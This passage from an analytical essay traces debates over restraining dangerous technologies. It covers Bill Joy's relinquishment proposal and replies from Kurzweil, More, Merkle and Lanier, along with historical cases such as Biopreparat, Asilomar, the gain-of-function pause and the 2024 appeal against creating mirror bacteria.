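The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The Atlantic Council puts the staff of the new organisation, Biopreparat, at around 60,000. It produced tons of anthrax, smallpox and other agents a year, often in strains that antibiotics could not treat. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural ones, according to the National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says no country has ever had a larger or more sophisticated programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted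 the violation in 1992, but Joy did not mention it in his essay eight years later.

So a government had secretly used one of Joy's three technologies to prepare for mass killing, under the treaty he held up as a model. This shows that a promise without inspections will not stop a determined state, though it does not show that inspections would have failed, because there were none. Joy wanted inspections, but he wrote as if negotiators had already worked out how to carry them out for biology. They had been trying since 1995, and the United States rejected their draft in 2001. In December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said there was still no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Guterres also credited the convention with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years. He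 may be right, but nobody knows how many other countries would have built such weapons without it.

The history of Biopreparat does support Joy on whistleblowers. Western governments learned how large Biopreparat was mainly because one of its institute directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Joy mentioned only in passing, would have been a better model. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, although Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined.

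### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the danger and often defended him against people who thought the technologies were impossible. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) gave four reasons not to give up a field as broad as nanotechnology.

Kurzweil began by arguing that technologies depend closely on one another. Nanotechnology, he said, was the result of engineers in every industry making things smaller, so a government could not cancel it like a single project. Like Joy, Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski. In the passage he chose, Kaczynski argues that medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics, computer science and other fields, so nobody can get rid of the "bad" parts of technology and keep the "good" ones. Kurzweil agreed, and thought Kaczynski was wrong only in believing that the harm outweighed the benefits.

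If Kaczynski is right that the good and bad parts of technology cannot be separated, Kurzweil's proposal also fails, because Kurzweil wanted to give up only the dangerous designs. He needed a weaker claim, that single designs are easier to separate than whole fields. This is reasonable for machines, since a government can forbid a robot that feeds and copies itself outdoors without ending chemistry research. It is less convincing for research on viruses, where the same experiment may help people treat a disease or kill with it.

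Kurzweil's second reason was that a ban would drive research underground, where it would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation" and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly skills. The Soviet programme is good evidence that research can continue in secret, but Biopreparat had a superpower's money and protection. A terrorist group has to hide from the police, recruit people it can trust and buy equipment without attracting attention, so it would probably make much slower progress than an open industry.

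Third, he argued that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for people, companies and countries. This is true of a country that stops alone. If all the main competitors stopped together, none would fall behind, although everyone would lose the products. The economic damage also depends on what they give up, and abandoning germ weapons did not harm the American economy.

Finally, Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that their treatments had to be cancelled because somebody might misuse the technology. He reminded readers that two centuries earlier almost everyone had lived a short, poor life full of disease. This is a strong objection to a ban on biotechnology, but a much weaker one to a ban on making a plague more contagious, for example. Joy's vagueness made it easy for critics to assume that he wanted to ban biotechnology as a whole.

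Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up specific dangerous designs but not the whole field. His examples were bans on machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment or that carry their own copying instructions, as the Foresight Institute and Merkle had proposed. Kurzweil conceded that Merkle's broadcast architecture was impossible in biology because living cells carry their own DNA, which he hoped nanotechnology would eventually replace. Fine-grained relinquishment therefore offers the least protection against engineered diseases, the most realistic of Joy's dangers.

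Kurzweil also wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance. He noted that intelligence agencies already automatically searched telephone calls for particular words. His plan, like Joy's, would therefore reduce people's privacy.

According to Kurzweil, he and Joy agreed that technology should progress and that people had to deal actively with its dangers, and disagreed only about the "granularity" of what to give up. This understates their disagreement, because Kurzweil's examples are bans on building things, while Joy also wanted to stop people from finding out how to build them. Once instructions are public, a ban on building depends on the restraint of everyone who can read them. Kurzweil later moved towards Joy on this point, and in 2005 they wrote an article criticising the publication of the genome of the 1918 flu virus.

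### Objections from More and Merkle

The philosopher Max More ran the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. In the institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling".

Max More thought Joy's proposal unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised wealth, health and military power. He wrote that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. But they had not failed completely. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do, so partial restraint can evidently last for decades. Restraint has been easier with nuclear weapons because they need uranium or plutonium, while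 Joy's concern was that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics need nothing so scarce.

More accepted voluntary, fine-grained relinquishment where a safer design was available. He opposed anything broader because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to speed up their research so that they would develop defences first. Glenn Reynolds took a similar view in an article that the Foresight Institute publicised. He suggested that the problem might be too little technology, since dangerous uses may have the advantage while nanotechnology is young.

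Merkle repeated the Foresight group's argument about the 0.01 percent who would ignore a ban. In comments to the magazine Ubiquity, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, he said that relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". This is correct for a weapon that one person can make from published instructions, but not for one that still requires a great deal of research. Suppose a technology needs 10,000 scientists for ten years, and 99.99 percent of them refuse to work on it. The one who remains has 100,000 years of work to do. Merkle's argument is therefore a reason to stop early, before anyone has discovered the dangerous part. Joy wanted to limit knowledge for much the same reason, writing that ideas are easy to copy and that "once they are out, they are out".

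In his ethical objection, More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is wise to believe in God, because believers sacrifice little and may gain an infinite reward. Similarly, giving up some research would be an obvious choice if it did little harm and greatly reduced the risk of extinction. More thought it would do great harm, because billions of people suffer from illness and hunger that the new technologies could relieve. He also thought it would make disaster more likely.

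Rough figures suggest that the disagreement between Joy and More depends on whether relinquishment would lower the risk of extinction. More than 50 million people died each year around 2000. If relinquishment caused a ten-year delay in cures that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, about 50 million more people would die. Extinction would have killed six billion. Counting only people alive at the time, relinquishment would make up for the deaths it caused if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points (50 million ÷ 6 billion). Counting future generations as well, a far smaller reduction would be enough. Joy could therefore accept More's view of the harm and still be right, as long as relinquishment noticeably lowered the risk. More denied that it would, and neither had evidence that could settle the question.

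More also had different values from Joy. He wrote that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he found "mere survival" inadequate and valued knowledge and progress more. But people have to survive to learn anything, so someone with More's values also has strong reasons to avoid extinction.

His ranking of the dangers now looks mistaken. He left genetic engineering out of his reply because he considered it insignificant compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, but bacteria and viruses can already copy themselves, while nobody has yet built an assembler. He was right to take AI seriously, although he remarked that it seemed to get further away with every step forward.

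### Computer viruses as a test case

Kurzweil's one example of people living with a self-replicating technology was the computer virus. When viruses first appeared, he wrote, some people feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through, but programmers developed a largely effective "immune system" of defences. He put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit of computers and networks.

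He gave no source or calculation for this figure. The I Love You virus spread worldwide by email in May 2000, five months before Kurzweil's article. Published estimates of its cost run from about $5 billion to $15 billion, though these are rough because most of the cost was lost working time. For the damage from this one virus to stay below a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computers and networks, those benefits would have had to be at least $5 trillion to $15 trillion that year, or 15 to 45 percent of world output. The lower figure might be defensible, but the upper one is hard to believe.

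The same test is easier to pass for later attacks because computers have become much more useful. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a worm that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage. To pass the test, computing would have had to be worth $10 trillion that year, about an eighth of world output, which is plausible. But NotPetya was only one of that year's attacks, so Kurzweil's number was probably too low, at least in bad years. His broader point, that the benefits are far greater than the damage, still holds. Even if computers added only 5 percent to world output in 2017, NotPetya cost about a quarter of one percent of that gain.

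Joy drew the opposite lesson from the I Love You virus. Speaking at Harvard just after it appeared, he warned that someone might soon distribute a "self-propagating bomb" as easily. In 2003 he said people were lucky that nobody had sent out a virus that erased disks, and that "hope is a lousy defense" (*Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Reiss, 2003). Some viruses had already erased disks by then, but none had caused damage on the scale of NotPetya, which later scrambled the data on infected computers beyond recovery.

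Computers are a poor guide to disease, partly because people can restore them after an attack but cannot bring back the dead. The shipping company Maersk, one of NotPetya's largest victims, reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days. Programmers can also send a repair to millions of machines within hours, whereas a vaccine needs months of testing and manufacture. Even so, defenders often fail to protect computers. WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed the fix. A young security researcher stopped most of its spread by registering a web address he had found in its code.

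Joy told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that attackers have an advantage because a defence has to be perfect, and that protection against every virus would require an immune system able to handle unknown threats. Requiring a perfect defence is too strict for computers, since people can tolerate thousands of infections a day, but it is much closer to the truth for a disease that could kill a large part of humanity, where a single failure may be too many. Kurzweil's ratio is a poor measure of that danger because damage can be small compared with benefits for 20 years and then exceed all of those benefits the next year.

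Kurzweil anticipated part of this objection. He argued that because computer viruses rarely kill anyone, people write them freely and society is relaxed in its response. Fewer people would make a deadly replicator, he said, and society would respond far more intensely. The Covid-19 pandemic showed that he was right about the intensity, but the response came only after the virus had spread. The record of computer viruses suggests that people can live with replicators whose damage they can repair, which leaves Joy's main worry unanswered.

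### Joy's later career and views

Joy continued to argue his case in public, facing Moravec and other optimists at a Stanford forum in 2000 before an audience of about 1,000. He impressed the crowd more than his fellow scientists. He also sent the essay to several hundred senior people at Sun and received about 25 replies, all supportive. He thought his own work on reliable software was harmless, because defenders need reliable tools more than attackers do.

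Joy left Sun in September 2003, and that December he told Reiss that he stood by everything he had written. He had also written two book manuscripts. The first was a warning, which he thought the attacks of September 11, 2001 had made unnecessary. The second proposed remedies, and he held it back because he was not satisfied with them. He admitted that the essay had offered no set of solutions, but said it would have been less striking with one.

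By 2003 Joy had changed his mind about who should enforce restraint. In 2000 he had wanted verification on an unprecedented scale, but he now said that centralised government programmes did not work and that scientists should police themselves, with international organisations promoting ethical conduct. He expected scientists to accept this only after a catastrophe.

Joy added more detail in 2004. Heron's *Bill Joy in NYT* summarises it from a New York Times Magazine article. Under his proposal, guilds of scientists could keep dangerous information, such as the genetic code of the plague, from the public. Companies doing research their peers considered risky would have to insure against catastrophe. Joy put the chance of a "civilization changing event" as high as 50 percent.

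Insurance would make companies take account of harm to other people. If a laboratory had a one-in-100,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage, a fair premium would be $100 million a year, and many projects would stop. But no insurer could pay a claim of $10 trillion, and nobody has the accident records needed to estimate such odds. Joy had noted a similar problem in an endnote to his 2000 essay, which quotes David Forrest's argument that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so making developers fully liable would in theory mean that nobody should develop nanotechnology.

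Joy became a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 2005. In *How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006), he said the firm had raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparation. The firm was seeking new antiviral drugs, better surveillance, faster diagnosis and vaccines that manufacturers could make quickly. Joy had argued in 2000 against relying on such defences, but he was now funding some of them. His firm had also set aside $100 million for new materials, and he was enthusiastic about carbon nanotubes, which are a product of nanotechnology but cannot copy themselves. In practice, he had moved close to Kurzweil's fine-grained position on what people should build.

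Joy still objected just as strongly to releasing dangerous information. He told Huang that scientists were doing something "really quite dangerous" by publishing the genetic sequences of deadly germs. He said society could greatly reduce the risk without losing much innovation, and he still preferred insurance to regulation. But he no longer expected humanity to die out this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess".

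Joy concentrated on green technology at Kleiner Perkins, where he stayed until 2014, according to DW's *Is the savior battery nigh?*. His search for better batteries led him to Ionic Materials, a company developing a solid plastic to replace the flammable liquid in batteries. He was on the company's board when Gardels asked why he had chosen batteries over social media, and he answered that he wanted to meet needs, not create "wants". He also called for government help to retire petrol cars and coal plants early, because he did not expect market forces alone to do so quickly enough.

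## Restraint in biology, from recombinant DNA to mirror bacteria

Twenty-six years before Joy's essay, biologists voluntarily stopped some of their experiments. Scientists and officials have tried several times since then to limit work on bacteria and viruses, with mixed results.

### The moratorium of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in laboratory animals, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria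 new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace it with graded precautions. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more securely a laboratory would have to contain it, and the riskiest experiments would stay off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued rules on this model in June 1976.

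Scientists often remember Asilomar as a model of self-government. The historian Luis Campos calls it "incredibly messy and human" in an interview for *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and Campos says the participants started work on guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability. Some politicians did not want to leave the matter to scientists. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of Harvard's experiments for several months.

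The NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s, and by 1982 diabetics could inject human insulin made by bacteria. No known outbreak has come from this research, even after the rules were relaxed, so the early fears were probably exaggerated. But nobody could be sure of that in 1974, and having time to think was worth a delay of several months.

### The genome of the 1918 influenza virus

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people. In October 2005 one team of scientists published the last part of the virus's genetic sequence, and another reported that it had rebuilt the virus and tested it in mice. The US government put the whole sequence in a public database.

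Joy and Kurzweil responded in the New York Times on 17 October with "Recipe for Destruction", which called the publication "extremely foolish" and compared it to publishing the design of an atomic bomb. They considered publishing the sequence worse, because making the virus from it would be easier than making a bomb from a design. They wanted scientific organisations to agree internationally to limit such publications, and called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

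The sequence is still public despite Joy and Kurzweil's article, which appeared after a US advisory board on biosecurity had supported publication. Scientists who defended the work said they needed to know what had made the virus so deadly in order to recognise similar strains and test drugs against them. Descendants of the 1918 virus still circulate, so most people now have some immunity to it. A new release would therefore be less dangerous than the original pandemic, but still not safe. Joy and Kurzweil might have had a better chance of stopping publication before the work was finished, but few people outside the field knew about it then.

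### The US funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Six years later the same problem came up with H5N1, a bird flu that has killed about half the people known to have caught it but rarely passes between people. In 2011 two laboratories, one American and one Dutch, produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The virologist Michael Imperiale, who sat on the advisory board, described the response in *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of a National Academies workshop. Officials learned of the experiments only when the laboratories submitted their papers. The board first wanted to keep the exact mutations from general readers, but later recommended publishing revised versions of both papers. Influenza researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work for about a year from January 2012, then resumed it.

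Accidents in the summer of 2014 led the government to intervene. A federal laboratory exposed its staff to anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. That October, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them.

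During the pause, scientists estimated the risk and got very different answers. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a total risk of about 1 to 10 percent. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch experiments, calculated that with his precautions the work would start a pandemic less than once in a billion years. Imperiale told the workshop that such estimates are very uncertain because data on accidents are scarce and nobody knows whether laboratories report them all.

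The government ended the pause in December 2017 and began to review risky projects one by one. It later approved new work by both bird flu laboratories. The pause lasted three years, much longer than the 1974 moratorium, but it covered only American federal money, and many of the researchers never agreed that it was necessary. The argument returned with Covid-19. Imperiale explains that people stopped distinguishing between experiments that might create a pandemic virus and ordinary laboratory work, and the debate became political. In May 2025 President Donald Trump again suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that gives a microbe harmful new abilities, until officials wrote stricter rules.

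### The scientists who turned against mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries asked the world not to create mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knew how to make. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed components. In mirror bacteria, every such molecule would have the opposite form. They could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and all the molecules would have to switch together.

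Chemists made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, and others immediately warned that a mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. For decades the danger seemed too remote to worry about. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," one participant, John Glass, told Ornes. The foundation awarded two grants that year, totaling nearly $4 million according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Chinese and German agencies also funded work on mirror biology.

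Glass recalled that no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease had been in the room. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had separately begun to pay the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biological dangers, including this one. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists in the same hope, but none could reassure him. In 2023 and 2024 a growing group of experts tried to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. The group included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared in the 2019 funding. Glass began "feeling ill" when Relman and a colleague explained the arguments to him, because his own work on synthetic cells might have helped cause a catastrophe.

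### Why immune systems and predators might fail

The group published its appeal in Science with a 299-page technical report. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. Immune cells normally kill them. But these cells recognise bacteria with chiral receptors, and a mirror molecule may fit such a receptor as badly as a left hand fits a right glove.

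The later stages of the immune response might fail too. To start making antibodies, the body usually cuts an invader's proteins into pieces and displays them to other immune cells. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Timothy Hand, an immunologist who signed the appeal, was at first unworried because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered how much has to happen before the body makes any. A mirror bacterium might therefore need no special adaptation to infect a host, and could infect people, animals and plants.

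In nature, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have less to eat, because most nutrients are chiral. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think many environments, including the insides of animals, contain enough of these to sustain mirror bacteria.

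A slow-growing organism can still spread if almost nothing kills it. Suppose ordinary bacteria divide every day and predators eat them just as fast, so their numbers stay level. If mirror bacteria divided only every four days but nothing ate them, they would double 15 times in two months and become about 33,000 times as numerous. This assumes they could compete with other organisms for enough food, and nobody knows whether they could.

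The scientists also considered the kind of safeguard that the Foresight Institute had recommended for nanotechnology, making the replicator depend on a substance that does not exist in nature. They rejected it as insufficient. If each of three independent safeguards failed in one cell in a million, all three would fail together in one cell in 10¹⁸, and a culture of a trillion (10¹²) bacteria would have a one-in-a-million chance of containing such a cell. That may be acceptable protection against random mutation, but it would not stop a person from removing all three on purpose, which Adamala and colleagues think would be fairly easy once the first mirror bacterium existed. They also doubt that people could distribute mirror antibiotics or resistant crops widely enough to protect whole ecosystems.

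### What they would stop and what they would allow

The appeal asks governments and institutions not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it. It would also stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggests monitoring sales of some chemical ingredients. These limits would apply "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

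The scientists want no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules, which may become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. They would also let most research on ordinary synthetic cells continue. They favour studying how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules, which would test their argument without anyone building a mirror organism. Their position is very close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment and much more specific than Joy's proposal.

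Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, warned at the National Academies workshop that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is in effect a prohibition. The mirror-life appeal has a criterion, but it may be impossible to meet. Experiments on molecules might show that immune systems can cope with mirror bacteria, but it is much harder to show that a new organism would be harmless in every soil and ocean without releasing it. In practice, the scientists are probably asking for a permanent ban.

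### The reviews of 2025 and 2026

Scientists and officials discussed the appeal at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, at the National Academies workshop that September, and at several other meetings. The workshop did not seek consensus. Participants mostly saw little danger in mirror molecules, but they disagreed about how mirror organisms would fare in nature. Several wanted clear technical milestones at which research would stop for review.

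*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that a statement signed at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar opposed creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The International Bioethics Committee of UNESCO, the United Nations (UN) agency for education and science, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to set "red lines" well before anyone could cross them. Several funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, refused to support work leading to mirror organisms. An American non-profit organisation and a Chinese arms control association jointly declared that such organisms "should never be created", according to the newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026).

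None of this binds a laboratory that has its own money. Charo pointed out that nobody could enforce the moratorium UNESCO's committee proposed. In February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in London, told Ireland he was disappointed that no major scientific body had imposed even a narrow one. The research seems to have stopped anyway. The scientists behind the appeal do not believe anyone is now trying to build mirror bacteria, although *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) notes that some laboratories have said their goal is a mirror cell.

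Kalra and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that the usual approach of waiting for warning signs would fail, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded. They advise the United States to work with China and to promise not to build mirror life even if it suspects another country of doing so. States are normally reluctant to make such a promise. It makes sense here if mirror bacteria would kill the people who released them along with everyone else, since copying a rival's weapon would then add to the danger and deter nobody. A government that believed it could control the bacteria would have less reason to agree.

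### What dissenting scientists say

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin also doubts that anyone will make a mirror organism soon, or that one would necessarily be dangerous. He ranked the threat "about position 382" among those facing humanity. Other critics point out that some sugars on cell surfaces, called glycans, already occur in left- and right-handed forms, and that immune systems recognise both.

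The point about glycans weakens the claim that a mirror bacterium would be invisible to the immune system, but recognising one kind of molecule may not be enough to kill the organism. Experiments could reduce this uncertainty. Ireland reports that computer simulations by Fady's organisation suggest few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, while the evidence that the bacteria would escape the immune system is less certain. Zhu's point about difficulty hardly conflicts with the appeal, which says the capability is at least a decade away.

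Esvelt replies to the doubters that losing humanity's whole future is not worth "any small fraction of the economy". Max More had objected to this kind of reasoning when Joy used it, because giving up biotechnology or nanotechnology would certainly do great harm. The objection is weak against a ban on mirror bacteria, which would sacrifice very little, but it becomes stronger as the ban widens to cover useful research.

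The practical dispute is about where research should stop, and in particular whether anyone should make a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that build proteins. Adamala would stop before that point because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants mirror ribosomes because they might make medicines more efficiently than chemistry can, and he sees a large gap between them and a living organism. Ellington has doubts about the danger, but he told the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

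In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, a RAND scientist argues for a wide margin. He says people who want to cause a catastrophe cannot do the long and expensive basic research themselves, so the way to stop them "is to not do their work for them". This answers Merkle's complaint that a ban is useless unless everyone obeys it, at least while most of the work remains to be done. But a wide margin may also prevent some useful medicines from being developed, and if Zhu is right about the gap, stopping at the ribosome would sacrifice them for little extra safety.

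### Conditions that made agreement easier

Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that mirror life is perhaps ten to 30 years away, so scientists could oppose it without destroying a finished product or many careers. The influenza researchers of 2014, by contrast, already had their viruses, and the pause interrupted their work. But the long timeline also lets officials say that it is too early to act, and Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many do.

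Few laboratories had the skills or the money, and some of their leaders joined the appeal. A small group of people who know one another can reach an agreement and notice if somebody breaks it. Restraint is harder to maintain when a technique is cheaper and more widespread, as with human gene editing. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit advised against using it to make heritable changes in people until society had reached a consensus. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited.

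Giving up mirror bacteria also meant losing almost no commercial value. Researchers once hoped to use them to make mirror-image drugs, but Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) explains that better chemical methods made that unnecessary. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the appeal, said the other motive for creating them was the challenge. Recombinant DNA promised far more, which helps explain why biologists in 1975 wanted rules that would let them resume their work. The Soviet Union had a strong military motive to break the Biological Weapons Convention, but mirror bacteria have little appeal to most governments as a weapon because they might kill their owner's own population.

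These conditions may not last. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warns that progress with mirror molecules could make a mirror organism cheaper to create and allow more people to create one. If mirror ribosomes prove useful for making drugs, companies will have a reason to develop the component that Adamala most wants to prevent. Luck also played a part. In Issues in Science and Technology, a University of Minnesota biologist who had worked on mirror cells writes that scientists were "lucky to catch the problem in time". Despite her training in biosafety, she missed the danger until other people showed her the evidence.

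## Jaron Lanier against belief in autonomous machines, 2000

A few months after Joy's essay appeared, Jaron Lanier (2000) published *One Half a Manifesto* on Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate one another. He rejected both Kurzweil's hope that computers would surpass people and Joy's fear that they would. Lanier argued that software was too poor for such computers to exist soon, and that believing in them was already doing harm. He called the essay half a manifesto because a full one would also have praised the parts of computer culture he loved.

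Cave reports in *Artificial Stupidity* that Lanier spent much of his twenties trying, and failing, to create software that would not break so easily.

### Six beliefs

Lanier used the name cybernetic totalism for the belief that people and the world are nothing but information processes that computers will surpass. He did not mean Wiener's cybernetics, which he admired as a great metaphor. The totalists' mistake, he thought, was to treat it as the only metaphor. He divided their creed into six beliefs:

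1. Patterns of information are the best and final way to understand reality.
2. People are no more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience does not exist, or is an unimportant side effect.
4. Darwin's account of evolution, or something like it, is also the best account of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law, the rapid and regular fall in the cost of computing, will improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed.
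6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will overwhelm everything else, including people, perhaps around 2020.

Lanier admitted his objections to the early beliefs rested partly on taste and faith. When the philosopher Daniel Dennett told him that experience was an illusion produced by the brain, Lanier answered that an illusion is itself an experience. He imagined each person drawing a "circle of empathy" around everything that deserves rights and consideration. He left computers outside his own circle and said no argument could prove him right.

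Lanier objected to the sixth belief on engineering grounds, and he asked readers to judge this objection separately. He thought people who predicted an upheaval had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones. Most of his critics addressed practical points like this one. Harvey Blume complained in The American Prospect that they had overlooked the most original part of the essay, its warning against any theory that claims to explain everything.

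### How people make software look intelligent

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a human judge exchanges messages with a person and a computer. If the judge cannot tell which is which, the computer passes. Lanier pointed out that a computer could pass because it had become more like a person or because the judge had become less intelligent.

Lanier thought people were lowering themselves in this way every day. They were making themselves stupid, he wrote, "in order to make the computer software seem smart". Americans took out loans they did not need because they knew credit-rating programs would score them higher for it. Lenders kept trusting the programs even though personal bankruptcies were rising at a time of low unemployment.

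The credit example shows that people sometimes adapt to a crude program and then overrate it. Lanier went further and claimed there was no difference between artificial intelligence and the acceptance of badly designed software. That is true only where the judge's impression is the sole evidence. In 1997 an IBM computer beat the world chess champion under unchanged rules. Where people can check a result against a fixed standard, they can tell whether the machine has improved or they have lowered their own standards.

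Lanier also thought the belief in intelligent machines led programmers to design worse products. Microsoft Word kept capitalising the "i" when he typed "tele-i", his abbreviation for a project called tele-immersion. He told Cave that programmers added such features because they had the idea of autonomous computers in their heads, and that users suffered as a result. He wanted programmers to take a Hippocratic oath that would oblige them to put current users ahead of future machines. Joy also wanted an oath, but his was meant to keep scientists from making dangerous things. Lanier did not propose to stop any research.

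### Why he expected software to lag

Lanier accepted that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years. But he called the state of software the "Great Shame of computer science". Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was far faster, but indexing took all night.

One reason Lanier gave is that the work a program has to do often grows faster than the amount of data. If data and processor speed both double every 18 months, and the work grows with the square of the data, each doubling creates four times as much work for a processor that is only twice as fast, so the job takes twice as long. After nine years, or six doublings, a one-hour job takes 64 hours. Indexing does not scale this badly, but Lanier's disk had also grown faster than the connection to it, which created a bottleneck.

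The deeper problem was what Lanier called brittleness, meaning that software "breaks before it bends". A living thing usually survives small faults, but one wrong character can stop a program. Large programs accumulate old code that other people wrote for other purposes, and each new part has to fit it exactly. Programmers in a hurry make this worse for those who work on the code later.

Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that a neural network running on an ordinary operating system might grow large enough to have an insight and rewrite the system beneath it. He replied that computers and living things are both built in layers, and that in every known example "a layer that can change fast also can't change very much". Germs evolve resistance to a drug within years but would take an immensely long time to evolve into owls. A programmer can write a small web program quickly, but it will look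 much like other small web programs.

Human culture is a strong counterexample. People's genes have changed little in the past 10,000 years, but in that time people have gone from stone tools to computers. A fast layer on top of a slow one can evidently change a great deal if it can store knowledge and build on it.

From this argument, Lanier concluded that Joy's microscopic robots would run old software, evolve as slowly as natural organisms, or do new things only with human help. In every case, he thought, people would be in control, "for better or for worse". This is the weakest passage in the essay, because a replicator can be deadly without being clever or new. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century without anyone modifying it. Lanier's argument gives reason to doubt that machines will redesign themselves, but it does little to address the danger from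 machines or organisms that merely copy themselves.

### The super-rich and the planet of helpdesks

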